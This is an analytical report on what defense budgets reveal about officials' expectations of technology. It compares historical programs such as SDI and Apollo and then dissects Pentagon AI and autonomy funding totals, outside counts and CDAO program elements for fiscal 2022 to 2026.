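In March 1983 Reagan called for defenses that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (quoted in Congressional Budget Office, *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989*, 1984). To set the resulting program's first budget, officials added up the missile-defense research that various agencies were already doing and got $1.6 billion. They then added $400 million to reach $2 billion, which they considered fitting for the President's rhetoric, according to Roland and Shiman. Four-fifths of the total was therefore existing work under a new name, and a crosscut total for AI can include relabeled work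 in the same way.

Cooper, who was still running DARPA, and his boss Richard DeLauer privately doubted the shield would work. They helped set up a separate office for it, partly to get the research out of their own agencies. Cooper later said the technologies "were not going to be successful in my lifetime".

The fiscal 1986 request allows an unusually direct comparison, because Cooper was involved with both programs. The administration asked for $3.7 billion for the missile shield, which Cooper thought would fail, and $142 million, one twenty-sixth as much, for Strategic Computing, which he believed in. The difference came from the President, who had made the shield a personal priority and had probably never heard of Kahn's plan.

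The requests kept growing. Reagan asked for $4.8 billion for fiscal 1987, and a Senate committee approved $3.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Committee Cuts 'Star Wars' Funding*. A year later Hale (1987), of the Congressional Budget Office, told a House panel that the Pentagon wanted $5.2 billion for fiscal 1988 and about $37 billion over five years. Congress never provided sums on that scale. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted more money for the program, reported in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* that by 1989 the program had received about $13 billion of the $26 billion originally planned for its first five years.

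Long-range projections were no more reliable. In 1991 the program's director expected funding to peak at roughly $7 billion a year between fiscal 1995 and 2000, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Clinton administration ended the program in 1993, after the government had spent about $30 billion on it. Two former program directors defended the investment that year in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), but the Pentagon never built the shield Reagan had described.

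Actual spending could have misled a reader in the other direction. Congress voted almost $1.4 billion for fiscal 1985, but five months into the year the Pentagon had spent only $34.5 million, or 2.5 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*. Opponents took this as a reason to cut the next request. But the slow spending was weak evidence of low ambition, because payments lag well behind appropriations.

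Officials justified heavy spending on the shield by telling Congress that they needed full funding to find out whether it was feasible. If a working shield would be valuable enough, even a 10 percent chance of success could justify billions of dollars of research. A large research request can therefore reflect high stakes and great uncertainty, even if no one expects success. Similarly, an official who thinks transformative AI is unlikely but possible might reasonably request as much as one who is sure of it.

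The size of the requests was still good evidence of what Reagan expected, since he seems to have been sincere, but poor evidence of what the people who understood the technology expected. This split continued after he left office. In December 1989 Dick Cheney, Secretary of Defense in the next administration, decided to recommend the full $4.6 billion that the program's office wanted, despite objections from many parts of the Pentagon, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

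### Apollo

Apollo cost $19.4 billion between fiscal 1960 and 1973. In its peak year, fiscal 1966, it accounted for $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion and 2.2 percent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its peak share of GDP matched the Manhattan Project's, although the government had very different reasons for the two programs and did not keep Apollo secret.

Congress agreed to fund the moon program in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. According to Roland and Shiman, President Kennedy wanted a bold technological project that would restore American prestige and distract the public from the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested removing salt from seawater, which could have improved health in much of the world. Kennedy replied that Wiesner was a great scientist but a lousy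 politician, and chose the moon. If the choice had depended on expected economic benefits, desalination would have been a serious competitor.

NASA's stated goals for Apollo were to land Americans on the moon and bring them home, achieve "preeminence in space", explore the moon, and develop skills and technology for later work in space. They did not include transforming the economy. Funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and then fell quickly, as one would expect of a project with a fixed end. If officials had expected space travel to transform the economy, they would have had good reason to keep spending.

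Apollo also suggests why Strategic Computing cost so little. NASA's engineers knew in 1961 roughly what they had to build, so they could spend billions of dollars building it. Most of the Manhattan Project's money likewise went into factories, once physicists had worked out what the factories should make. In the 1980s nobody knew how to build an intelligent machine, so DARPA had much less to buy. Schwartz argued that a crash program could not supply the missing ideas. A small budget may therefore mean that officials expect little from a technology, or that they expect a lot but do not yet know how to build it.

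### Hits and misses

The table separates two ways of reading the public record, one based only on the size of the program's budget and the other on what officials published about its purpose. A "hit" means the reader would have judged the officials' expectations correctly, whether or not the technology later worked.

| Program | What officials expected | Size of the budget | Published purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
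| Manhattan Project | A weapon that could decide the war | Miss: the money was under other headings | Miss: officials published nothing |
| Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence within about ten years | Miss: 0.04 percent of the defense budget | Hit, apart from some salesmanship |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Reagan expected a shield; Cooper and DeLauer expected failure | Probably a hit for Reagan, a miss for the other two | Partial hit: officials said they were testing feasibility |
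| Apollo | A moon landing and greater prestige | Miss, for a reader who took it as a sign of expected economic change | Hit |

Published plans were a better guide to expectations than budget amounts, but four cases are too few to establish how reliable either method is. Budget size was right in at most one case. A method that is right half the time would do that badly in about 31 percent of random samples of four cases.

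These cases are also not a random sample. People remember them because they were large, dramatic or both, and in all four at least one powerful or well-placed person had high hopes. None is a technology that officials expected little from and spent little on, though most minor lines in any defense budget probably fit that description. For those technologies, a small request would have been an accurate guide to expectations, so the table makes budgets look less informative than they usually are. Strategic Computing and the missile shield also took place in the same decade and department and involved some of the same officials, so they are not fully independent cases.

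Four cases are enough to refute a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions. Strategic Computing shows that a tiny share of the defense budget does not prove that the responsible officials expect little from a technology. Nor do billions of dollars in funding prove that they expect success, as the missile shield shows. Estimating how often such exceptions occur would require a much larger sample, including the many technologies that the Pentagon funded modestly and that are now forgotten.

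## The Pentagon's own AI and autonomy totals, fiscal 2024 to 2026

In the historical cases, officials' published descriptions of a program were a better guide to their expectations than its share of the budget. Descriptions also matter for the Pentagon's recent totals, because officials changed what they counted in fiscal 2026.

| Request | Headline figure | What it was for | Pentagon total | Share |
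|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | $874 million | AI | $742.2 billion | 0.12 percent |
| Fiscal 2023 | Sources disagree | | | |
| Fiscal 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI | $842.0 billion | 0.21 percent |
| Fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI | $849.8 billion | 0.21 percent |
| Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $961.6 billion | 1.39 percent |

The Pentagon totals from fiscal 2024 on are the amounts requested. For fiscal 2022, the table uses the $742.2 billion that the Pentagon received, excluding emergency funding, as the Department of Defense reported in March 2023. The fiscal 2026 total includes $113.3 billion in mandatory funding because the $13.4 billion also includes mandatory money. Dividing by the discretionary request alone would give a misleading 1.6 percent.

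### An increase that began before ChatGPT

Fox News reported an AI total of $874 million for fiscal 2022. Sources disagree on whether the fiscal 2023 request included an AI total, and Fox News reported that it did not. The clearest comparison is therefore between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024, over which the AI total slightly more than doubled.

Part of that increase may come from a broader definition. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2*, the $1.8 billion covered workforce development and data management, but it is unclear whether the $874 million did. Fox News counted the whole $1.8 billion as research funding, which is doubtful because the Pentagon normally pays for training staff and running databases from operation and maintenance funds.

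If the increase was real, it came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The AI total then stayed flat in fiscal 2025, the first request that the services drew up after ChatGPT's release. If language models had impressed the people writing the budget, one would expect the increase to have come after the release.

Competition with China may explain some of the earlier increase. Parham Eftekhari of CyberRisk Alliance, a cybersecurity company, told Fox News that the request would bring American spending close to China's, reportedly about $1.6 billion a year for military AI. He cautioned that public estimates of Chinese spending were unverified.

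Some members of Congress wanted the growth to continue. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who helped lead the Senate AI Caucus, told Fox News that AI funding should rise faster than inflation, but the published figure was no higher a year later.

### The spending cap and the flat fiscal 2025 request

In June 2023 President Biden signed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which suspended the limit on government borrowing in exchange for caps on discretionary spending. The cap for national defense in fiscal 2025 was about $895 billion, and exceeding it would have triggered automatic cuts, known as sequestration. The Pentagon's request of $849.8 billion fit under the cap and was 0.9 percent larger than its request a year earlier, according to the Department of Defense.

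Officials attributed the flat AI figure to the cap. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* that the department had put readiness and people first and had trimmed programs that would not deliver until the 2030s. Officials also told DefenseScoop that AI was still a top priority. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks gave reporters much the same account and added that the defense budget would have to grow in later years to meet the department's goals.

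C4ISRNET reported that the request for CJADC2, the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, was also flat at $1.4 billion. This makes it less likely that officials had lost interest in AI specifically. But CJADC2 relies partly on AI to sort its data, so the two figures are not fully independent.

Calling the AI total flat is also only approximate. Officials rounded the total to the nearest $100 million, so it could have risen or fallen by more than 5 percent without changing the rounded figure.

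The cap limited the whole budget, but the Pentagon could still choose how to divide it. The next table compares the two requests, using the Department of Defense's overview books and C4ISRNET's reporting.

| Item | Fiscal 2024 request | Fiscal 2025 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines | $6.2 billion | $9.9 billion | +60 percent |
| Office of Strategic Capital | $115 million | $144 million | +25 percent |
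| Cyberspace activities | $13.5 billion | $14.5 billion | +7 percent |
| Readiness | $146.0 billion | $147.5 billion | +1 percent |
| AI | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | None |
| CJADC2 | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | None |
| All research, development, test and evaluation | $145.0 billion | $143.2 billion | −1 percent |
| Science and technology (the early stages of research) | $17.8 billion | $17.2 billion | −3 percent |
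| Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (field trials of new technology) | Over $650 million | About $450 million | About −30 percent |

AI funding was not cut, as research funding was overall, but it also did not grow, as funding for submarines and cyberspace did. The $3.7 billion increase for the Columbia class alone was about twice the AI total. Pay and benefits for civilian employees rose by another $3.3 billion, and together the two increases made up most of the budget's $7.8 billion growth.

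The Navy's existing missile submarines are wearing out, and the Pentagon had planned for years to start replacing them around 2030. Officials could not easily postpone the replacements to pay for AI, and much of the civilian payroll was just as hard to cut. The cap is therefore a good explanation for why AI did not receive billions more.

The spending cap can explain why the Pentagon's AI request did not rise in fiscal 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for the starting level of $1.8 billion. The Pentagon had already requested that amount for fiscal 2024, in a budget sent to Congress in March 2023, three months before the cap became law.

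The Pentagon slowed the Navy's and the Air Force's next fighter programs and reduced some of the Space Force's experiments. Its official reason was that near-term readiness mattered more, and the figures fit that explanation better than they fit an expectation of transformative AI by the early 2030s. Officials with that expectation might also have delayed the fighters, which could be outdated on arrival, but they would probably have moved some of the savings into AI, and the AI total stayed the same.

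### A total that officials could not itemize

Mike McCord, then the Pentagon's comptroller, warned reporters against reading too much into the $1.8 billion. He said AI was in so many programs that the total was "a little hard to put your arms around" and did not necessarily reflect AI's impact. He promised an accurate inventory as soon as possible. When DefenseScoop asked which programs the total included, officials could not immediately give a full list.

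McCord's explanation is plausible. Suppose a fighter's new radar uses machine learning to tell one aircraft from another. The radar's cost would normally appear under the fighter, and an analyst compiling an AI total would have to decide whether to count all of it, only the software, or nothing. Reasonable choices could easily change the total by a large factor, and the $1.8 billion probably leaves out a good deal of spending on AI inside weapons.

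The Pentagon described the total in almost identical words for fiscal 2024 and 2025, so the two figures are probably comparable even if both are too low.

The missing list is also weak evidence about how the Pentagon was managing AI. Congress's audit office counted more than 685 AI projects, according to C4ISRNET. If the $1.8 billion had covered all of them, the average project would have received about $2.6 million. Leaders who believed AI would soon transform the balance of power would presumably have wanted a few large efforts and known what was in them. Hundreds of mostly small projects look more like many offices trying out a useful tool.

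### The parts of the $13.4 billion

In June 2025, a senior defense official broke down the $13.4 billion fiscal 2026 figure for reporters in the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*. The shares below are percentages of that total.

| Part | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion | 70 percent |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion | 13 percent |
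| Software and other work across all the systems | $1.2 billion | 9 percent |
| Underwater systems | $734 million | 5 percent |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 2 percent |

(The official transcript gives the underwater figure as $7.34 million, evidently an error for the $734 million that Defense Daily reported.)

The five parts add up to $13.24 billion, about $160 million short of the total. Rounding could explain the gap only if officials had rounded the three largest parts down by almost as much as possible, so the official may have left out a small item.

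Adding a reported $200 million for AI and automation would bring the sum of the five parts to $13.44 billion, which rounds to the right total, but this is probably not the missing item. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, mentioned the $200 million directly after listing the five parts, but its article also connects the money with the audit of the Pentagon's accounts. In the transcript, the money belongs to a separate $1.8 billion package for that audit. Even if it were part of the $13.4 billion, it would make up only 1.5 percent of the total.

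The official said the $1.2 billion for software would pay for "the autonomy software" and whatever else lets the systems work together "with a central brain". The total also includes other AI work. An Air Force official told the same briefing that the service wanted $807 million for its collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Some of that money would fund autonomy development through Project Venom, which tests self-flying software on F-16s. The Pentagon probably counted the $807 million under aircraft, in which case part of the 70 percent is also AI work.

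Most of the money for aircraft and boats probably pays for engines, airframes, hulls and sensors. The Navy's share, for example, included three MQ-25s, uncrewed tankers that refuel other aircraft in flight. An MQ-25 needs reliable software to land on a ship, but a large part of its cost comes from building the airplane.

### How a drone total became an AI total

The $13.4 billion figure became linked to AI through a reporter's question. At the June briefing, Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop asked how much the Pentagon wanted for AI in fiscal 2026 and how that compared with fiscal 2025. The senior official answered with the $13.4 billion "for autonomy and autonomous systems" and did not give a comparison. When another reporter later asked about spending on offensive drones, the official cited the same $13.4 billion, which was "all largely geared towards those platforms". The figure fits the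 question about drones much better than the question about AI.

The written documents describe the $13.4 billion more precisely. The Department of Defense's June 2025 overview slides and the full overview book published in July both list it as "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems". That label does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and "remotely operated" could include drones like the Reaper.

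The $13.4 billion was a crosscut total, spread across hundreds of budget lines. Press reports then combined the reporter's question with the official's answer. MeriTalk, for instance, wrongly reported that the Pentagon had created a separate budget line for "autonomy and AI systems". The official had encouraged the idea of a separate line by speaking of "our autonomy line".

The Pentagon did not promote the $13.4 billion figure very hard. Its news article on the briefing, *Senior Officials Outline President's Proposed FY26 Defense Budget*, lists eleven allocations in the request, including $25 billion for missile defense, $3.1 billion for F-15EX fighters and $1.2 billion for a loan program. The list includes neither AI nor autonomy, although the $13.4 billion was larger than most of the items on it. The omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that officials did not consider autonomy, let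 alone AI, one of the budget's main themes.

### Why the sevenfold increase is not real

The $13.4 billion total is 7.4 times the previous year's $1.8 billion, but the two totals measure different things. A real increase of that size in AI funding in one year would be a rare departure from the usual pattern of small budget changes, and strong evidence that officials had changed their minds about AI.

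The $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal 2025 cannot have included everything that officials later counted as autonomy. A Navy official told the June briefing that the Navy and Marine Corps wanted $5.3 billion for autonomy, $2.2 billion more than in fiscal 2025. That implies they had about $3.1 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2025, well above the whole Pentagon's AI request for that year.

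The Navy's figures are also the only official ones that compare fiscal 2025 and 2026 on a single definition, and they imply an increase of about 70 percent. If the rest of the Pentagon's autonomy funding grew at the same rate, the total would have been roughly $7.8 billion in fiscal 2025. This is a guess, because the other services gave no comparable figures and the Navy may not have been typical. Still, it suggests that autonomy funding grew quickly in fiscal 2026, though by far less than sevenfold.

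The $1.2 billion for autonomy software within the fiscal 2026 total also can't be compared directly with the $1.8 billion for AI, because it leaves out data management, workforce training and any AI unrelated to drones. That comparison would show AI funding falling by a third, and it has about as little justification as the one that shows a large increase.

The AI totals for fiscal 2024 and 2025 came from discretionary requests, but the figures on the June 2025 slides combine discretionary and mandatory money, according to a note on them. Neither the slides nor the list of investments in the Department of Defense's overview book shows how much of the $13.4 billion was mandatory. The book does give the split for each nuclear weapons system. All of the $1.9 billion for a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile was mandatory, as was $4.5 billion of the $10.3 billion for the B-21 bomber. Because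 the split varied so much between programs, the Pentagon-wide average of 12 percent is a poor guide to the mandatory share of autonomy money.

The Pentagon's discretionary request for fiscal 2026 was $848.3 billion, exactly what Congress had provided for fiscal 2025, so all of the growth in its budget came from mandatory money in the reconciliation bill. If much of the new drone money came from that bill, officials did not have to take it from anything else, which makes the increase weaker evidence of their beliefs.

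Officials also moved nearly $30 billion from lower priorities to higher ones that year. When a reporter asked which programs had gained, a senior military officer gave as examples the F-47 fighter, sensors in space, missile defense, munitions and barracks. The officer did not mention drones or AI, though some of the $30 billion may have gone to them.

### AI without a price

The Pentagon's main public documents on the fiscal 2026 request do not give the AI total on the older definition that would allow a direct comparison with earlier years. The AI paragraph in the July 2025 overview book refers to "crucial" investments without giving an amount. Nearby paragraphs give amounts for other technologies: $2.9 billion for microelectronics, $223.7 million for an office that develops laser and microwave weapons, $190.2 million for making chemicals and materials with biotechnology, and $59.5 million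 for a program on quantum sensors.

AI might be different because it is, in the book's words, "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system" rather than a single technology to develop. McCord had told reporters something similar a year earlier under a different administration, so the reluctance to put a number on AI probably has more to do with accounting than with politics. The book's other chapters support this, mentioning AI in work on cyber operations, biological defense, special operations and weapons testing without separating its cost.

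Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because officials published an AI total in each of the previous two years. They also produced a figure for defenses against drones and other unmanned systems, which are likewise spread across the services. The overview book uses one definition to list $2.7 billion for fiscal 2024, $2.2 billion for fiscal 2025 and $3.2 billion requested for fiscal 2026, so readers can see that the effort shrank and then grew. A similar table for AI would have been possible, though it would have taken more work.

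The paragraph on AI also emphasizes using what private companies develop. It says that learning to deploy AI safely, while drawing on private investment, is "paramount" for national security. Its main example is linking sensors to weapons so that forces can strike distant targets faster. Officials here present AI as a way to fight better. They could still have expected much more from AI than they put into a budget document, but the official AI totals end with fiscal 2025 and do not show whether that expectation was growing.

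## Outside counts, program lines and five-year projections

The Pentagon could not itemize its own AI total, so outsiders have tried to count the money themselves. Most search the justification books, which accompany each budget request and describe the work under every budget line. One such count for fiscal 2025 is more than eleven times the official figure.

### Searching for keywords

Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, produced the largest count. *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) puts AI-related programs at $20.9 billion, including $19.8 billion in the research account, compared with the official $1.8 billion. Deltek counts the full cost of any program that uses AI at least in part, because the budget data don't show how much goes to each technology. Its total is therefore close to an upper limit for unclassified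 AI research and procurement, yet it is only 2.5 percent of the Pentagon's request.

By the same method, the fiscal 2025 total was $25 million higher than the year before but $2.4 billion lower than in fiscal 2023. A few large cuts account for the drop since 2023, and the number of programs that mention AI went up, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a loss of interest in AI. Deltek also seems to have compared what Congress provided for 2023 with what the Pentagon requested for the later years, and Congress often adds money to research requests. Army Missile Defense Systems Integration, one of the shrinking programs Deltek names, received $117.7 million in fiscal 2023. The Pentagon requested $12.9 million for it for fiscal 2024, but the final amount was $48.8 million.

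Keyword counts can also rise without any new money. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, searched the fiscal 2020 research request for five terms, including "machine learning" and "neural network". Cornillie's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* reported 346 activities worth $4 billion, up from 123 activities worth $1.4 billion a year earlier. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" to the search roughly doubled the result, to 678 activities worth $7.9 billion.

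Only 92 of the 346 activities were new, and they accounted for $1 billion. The other 254 had existed the year before, when only 123 activities matched the search. Unless officials had split some activities in two, at least 131 must have newly matched it. Cornillie found that more than 70 had no recognizable AI component before, and suggested that officials might be "AI-washing", or exaggerating a program's use of AI to attract money. Some of these programs may really have added AI, since the technology was spreading then.

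In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) at CSET, the Georgetown policy center, examined early-stage research in the fiscal 2020 budget books of the services and DARPA, looking inside each program element. Program elements contain projects, and most projects contain smaller pieces that the study calls components. AI funding for fiscal 2018 to 2020 came to about $5.9 billion, whether counted by components that mention AI or by whole program elements. A maximum estimate, which combines all the levels, was $11.6 billion.

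The two totals are equal by coincidence. For DARPA, counting whole elements gave $3.1 billion and counting components gave $1.6 billion. The Navy's total was lower by element ($1.4 billion) than by component ($2.5 billion), because much of its AI work was inside elements whose descriptions didn't mention AI. The Air Force had the opposite problem in an element for university research, which would cost $1.15 billion over seven years. The element's description listed AI among several topics, but none of its six components mentioned AI.

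Konaev and colleagues also measured how far AI and autonomy overlap. More than two-thirds of the AI money also counted as autonomy money, but less than a third of the autonomy money counted as AI. The first share is high partly because of the search terms. "Autonomous vehicle" was on the AI list and "autonomous" was on the autonomy list, so any component that mentioned autonomous vehicles counted as both. The second share is more informative, because it shows that most autonomy research matched none of about a hundred AI terms. The AI share of the $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026 is probably even smaller, since much of that money is for finished aircraft and boats. They also note that the Pentagon published separate figures for autonomy ($1.7 billion) and AI ($800 million) in its fiscal 2021 request.

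For fiscal 2026, Sherman counted budget lines instead of dollars. Of the 348 lines that mentioned autonomy or remote operation, 62 were in procurement, and most of the rest were presumably in research. According to the Department of Defense, the fiscal 2025 request contained 1,191 procurement lines and 1,122 research lines. If the numbers were similar a year later, about 5 percent of procurement lines and up to about a quarter of research lines mentioned these terms. The idea of autonomy had spread widely through military research, but the number of lines is a poor measure of spending, since one procurement line for drones can cost more than dozens of research projects.

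### The Pentagon's first AI inventory

The figure of 685 AI projects reported by C4ISRNET comes from the Pentagon's first attempt to list them. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later merged into the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), sent the list to Congress in April 2021. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit for Congress, found that the entries were project and line-item accounts with some AI work in them. The list left out all classified work and everything paid for with operation and maintenance funds, including the center's own operating budget. Officials could not estimate how many activities were missing, so the number of AI projects and their average size remained unknown.

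The inventory also had no funding total, because AI is not a separate line in the budget. The Pentagon's rules for reporting information technology spending made the work harder because they exempt software built into weapons. An official told GAO that the AI totals the department published for fiscal 2021 and 2022 covered the center's budget and some other investments, but not all AI spending. This is another reason to doubt part of the apparent doubling between fiscal 2022 and 2024.

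GAO also reviewed nine AI strategies and plans from across the department to see whether they explained what resources and investments they needed. Five did so in part and four not at all. According to Pentagon strategy at the time, AI would transform the character of warfare, yet officials had not worked out what acting on that belief would cost. This is some evidence that the belief had little influence on the budget, though it could also mean that the people who wrote the strategies had no say over spending.

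The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO now lists six as implemented. One of the six asked for a high-level plan or roadmap for completing the inventory. GAO closed it after the Pentagon gave the White House budget office a plan for tracking AI investments, so the closure does not mean the inventory is complete. Officials had expected to meet Congress's remaining requirements for the inventory by August 2022, but in March 2024 the Pentagon's comptroller was still promising an accurate one.

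Another recommendation led to a common vocabulary for AI, issued in September 2023. The one still open is for the Pentagon to define which offices are responsible for what. The CDAO published its charter in November 2024 but had not issued the directive on roles by August 2025, when the department reorganized the office. Unclear responsibilities would make any count harder, because no single office has to know the total.

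### Counting contracts

Contracts provide a measure of AI spending that doesn't depend on the budget's categories. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. The Pentagon had signed 1,319 of them. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, but the contracts' ceilings, the most the government might eventually pay, totaled $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for almost 99 percent of that total.

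The previous batch, from January 2022 to September 2023, had commitments of $675 million. The later period was about 1.5 times as long, so commitments per month rose roughly sevenfold, much faster than in any count of the budget for those years. Part of the difference comes from broader coverage, because contracts include operation and maintenance money, which most budget searches leave out. But officials and companies also had more reason to put "AI" in a contract description after ChatGPT became famous, and the full value of a broad technology contract is counted if it mentions AI.

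If the Pentagon's share of the committed money was close to its share of the ceilings, it was committing almost $3 billion a year, well above the official AI total of $1.8 billion. So the official total was probably too low, the contract count was too high, or both. Denford and colleagues concluded that the government was still experimenting, partly because 87 percent of the companies had only one or two contracts.

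### One program, many totals

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose the Navy requests $100 million for a program element to develop an uncrewed patrol boat. It plans to spend $55 million on the hull and engine, $35 million on sensors and $10 million on sea trials. The sensor money includes $12 million for machine-learning software that recognizes other ships. The element's overview mentions "artificial intelligence" and "autonomous" once each. Later the Navy signs a contract for the software. The contract has a ceiling of $40 million over several years, with $8 million committed at the start.

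| Method | What it would count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deltek | The whole program, because it uses AI | $100 million |
| Konaev and colleagues, by program element | The whole program, because its overview mentions AI | $100 million |
| Konaev and colleagues, by component | The recognition software | $12 million |
| Cornillie | The recognition software, if it has its own budget activity | $12 million |
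| Sherman | The line, because it mentions autonomy | One line |
| The Pentagon's 2021 inventory | The account, because it includes AI | One account, with no amount |
| An official AI total | Whatever an analyst considers AI | From nothing to $100 million |
| An official total for autonomous systems | Probably the whole boat | Up to $100 million |
| Denford and colleagues | The software contract, if its description mentions AI | $8 million committed, $40 million ceiling |

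Each of these results is valid for a different question. The $12 million is what the Navy is paying for AI software. The $100 million is a better measure of what it is paying for weapons that depend on AI, though the boat might still float and steer without the software.

The wording of the overview affects the count as much as the counting method does. If the overview had not mentioned AI, the count by program element would have been zero. If the program manager then added "AI-enabled" to the overview the next year, the count would rise to $100 million, even though the Navy was still spending the same $12 million on the software.

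### Trends that survive a change of method

Totals produced by different methods are not worth comparing, because the choice of method changes the total more than most policy changes would. Year-to-year comparisons within one method are safer, since errors that repeat every year partly cancel out.

The finding that the AI request was flat in fiscal 2025 is well supported. The official total stayed at $1.8 billion, and Deltek's much broader total, which came from a search of the justification books, rose by about 0.1 percent. Rounding or a reused estimate could explain the flat official figure, but neither would explain Deltek's similar result. The two counts are not fully independent, because both describe the same request.

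Several counts also show growth before ChatGPT. The official total rose between fiscal 2022 and 2024, Cornillie's count almost tripled between fiscal 2019 and 2020, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's budget went from $89 million in fiscal 2019 to $278.2 million in fiscal 2021, according to GAO. Broader definitions and AI-washing affect the first two increases, but the third is in a single office's budget, so it is much less likely to be illusory. However, a new office getting established would explain that increase at least as well as a changed view of the technology would.

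The rise in fiscal 2026 is less certain because the Pentagon changed its headline category that year and there is no earlier equivalent of Sherman's count of budget lines. Individual budget lines are the best remaining way to check whether AI money grew.

### The CDAO's program elements

The CDAO's main program element, and its largest in the fiscal 2025 request, is 0604123D8Z. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a page on a commercial site that republishes budget data, describes the element as including a data platform called Advana, tools for building and testing AI, training for data specialists, and a team that offers rewards for finding security flaws. Even the main program element of the Pentagon's AI office therefore partly funds ordinary data work.

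The element received $274.9 million in fiscal 2023. The Pentagon requested $615.2 million for it in fiscal 2024, $371.8 million in fiscal 2025 and $9.2 million in fiscal 2026. Someone who followed only this element would think that officials had become excited about AI and then given up on it.

Most of these swings come from money moving between elements. The table combines the Department of Defense's lists of research programs from March 2024 and June 2025, with amounts in millions of dollars. "Final" means the amount in a later list, after changes by Congress and the department.

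| Element | 2023 final | 2024 request | 2024 final | 2025 request | 2025 enacted | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO main element | 274.9 | 615.2 | 340.9 | 371.8 | 383.0 | 9.2 |
| JADC2 (linking sensors and commanders) | – | – | 359.1 | 222.9 | 301.3 | 297.8 |
| Alpha-1 (shared services for building AI) | – | – | 52.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 582.6 |
| CDAO intelligence element | 70.8 | 34.4 | 45.3 | – | – | – |
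| CDAO management element | 12.4 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | – |
| Total | 358.0 | 666.8 | 811.1 | 657.3 | 746.9 | 889.6 |

The supposed cut in fiscal 2025 almost disappears when the total includes JADC2 and Alpha-1, which got their own program elements that year. The combined request fell by only 1.4 percent, making this a third measure on which fiscal 2025 was roughly flat. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* confirms that the CDAO leads the JADC2 work, though much of that work is about sharing data rather than AI.

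The combined request for fiscal 2024 was 86 percent above what the office had received the year before. The plans for fiscal 2024 mostly predated ChatGPT, so language models are an unlikely cause of the increase. A more ordinary explanation is that the Pentagon had created the CDAO in 2022 and was still giving it work and money.

The intelligence element paid for Project Maven, which began in 2017 and uses AI to analyze images such as drone footage. According to HigherGov, some of the money and responsibility moved to the Navy and the Defense Intelligence Agency, so the element's disappearance after fiscal 2024 does not mean that the Pentagon ended Maven.

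The fiscal 2026 total depends partly on whether one counts the $140.7 million in mandatory money in the Alpha-1 request. Without it, the combined request for Alpha-1 and the main element was $748.8 million, almost exactly what Congress had provided for fiscal 2025. The nearly elevenfold increase in Alpha-1 would then be mostly money moved from the main element.

The other sum is $402.8 million for a new element called "Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities", which the Department of Defense lists under the Secretary's office without naming the CDAO. Its title fits Advana, and it appeared in the year that the main element shrank to almost nothing. If it belongs to the CDAO, the discretionary request grew by 54 percent. The element is part of a pilot program that lets one budget line pay for both developing and running software, so some of that growth could be running costs that would previously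 have come from operation and maintenance.

The AI office's research money in fiscal 2026 was therefore either about level or up by roughly half, before counting mandatory funds. Both results are far below the sevenfold rise that the headline totals seem to show. HigherGov describes the Alpha-1 request as a "significant realignment and expansion", with a new project to collect and label data for autonomous systems and to generate artificial training data. This is evidence of some real growth, and the new work would mainly help build better autonomous weapons.

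A CDAO official told MeriTalk that the office also planned to eliminate its chief technology officer's directorate as part of an efficiency drive. Leaders who expected transformative AI within a few years would have little reason to leave the Pentagon's central AI office with less technical leadership, though they might still cut a badly run directorate.

### Testing, computing and misleading titles

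Spending on testing is one of the small budget items that could indicate an expectation of transformative AI. The CDAO's management element paid for tools to test AI systems for safety and performance, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. The Pentagon requested $17.2 million for the element for fiscal 2024, $9.3 million for fiscal 2025 and nothing for fiscal 2026. It said it was consolidating the testing work elsewhere, so the work may have continued at the same level or grown, but this is harder to tell without a separate item. The amounts were already small when they were listed separately.

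The Army program that supplies supercomputers to scientists across the Pentagon shows no sign of a buildup either. It received $293.0 million in fiscal 2023, and the request for fiscal 2026 was $241.9 million. This is fairly weak evidence about AI, since the machines mostly run physics and engineering simulations and the Pentagon could rent AI computing from cloud companies. But it suggests that officials had not decided to turn the program into a large AI effort.

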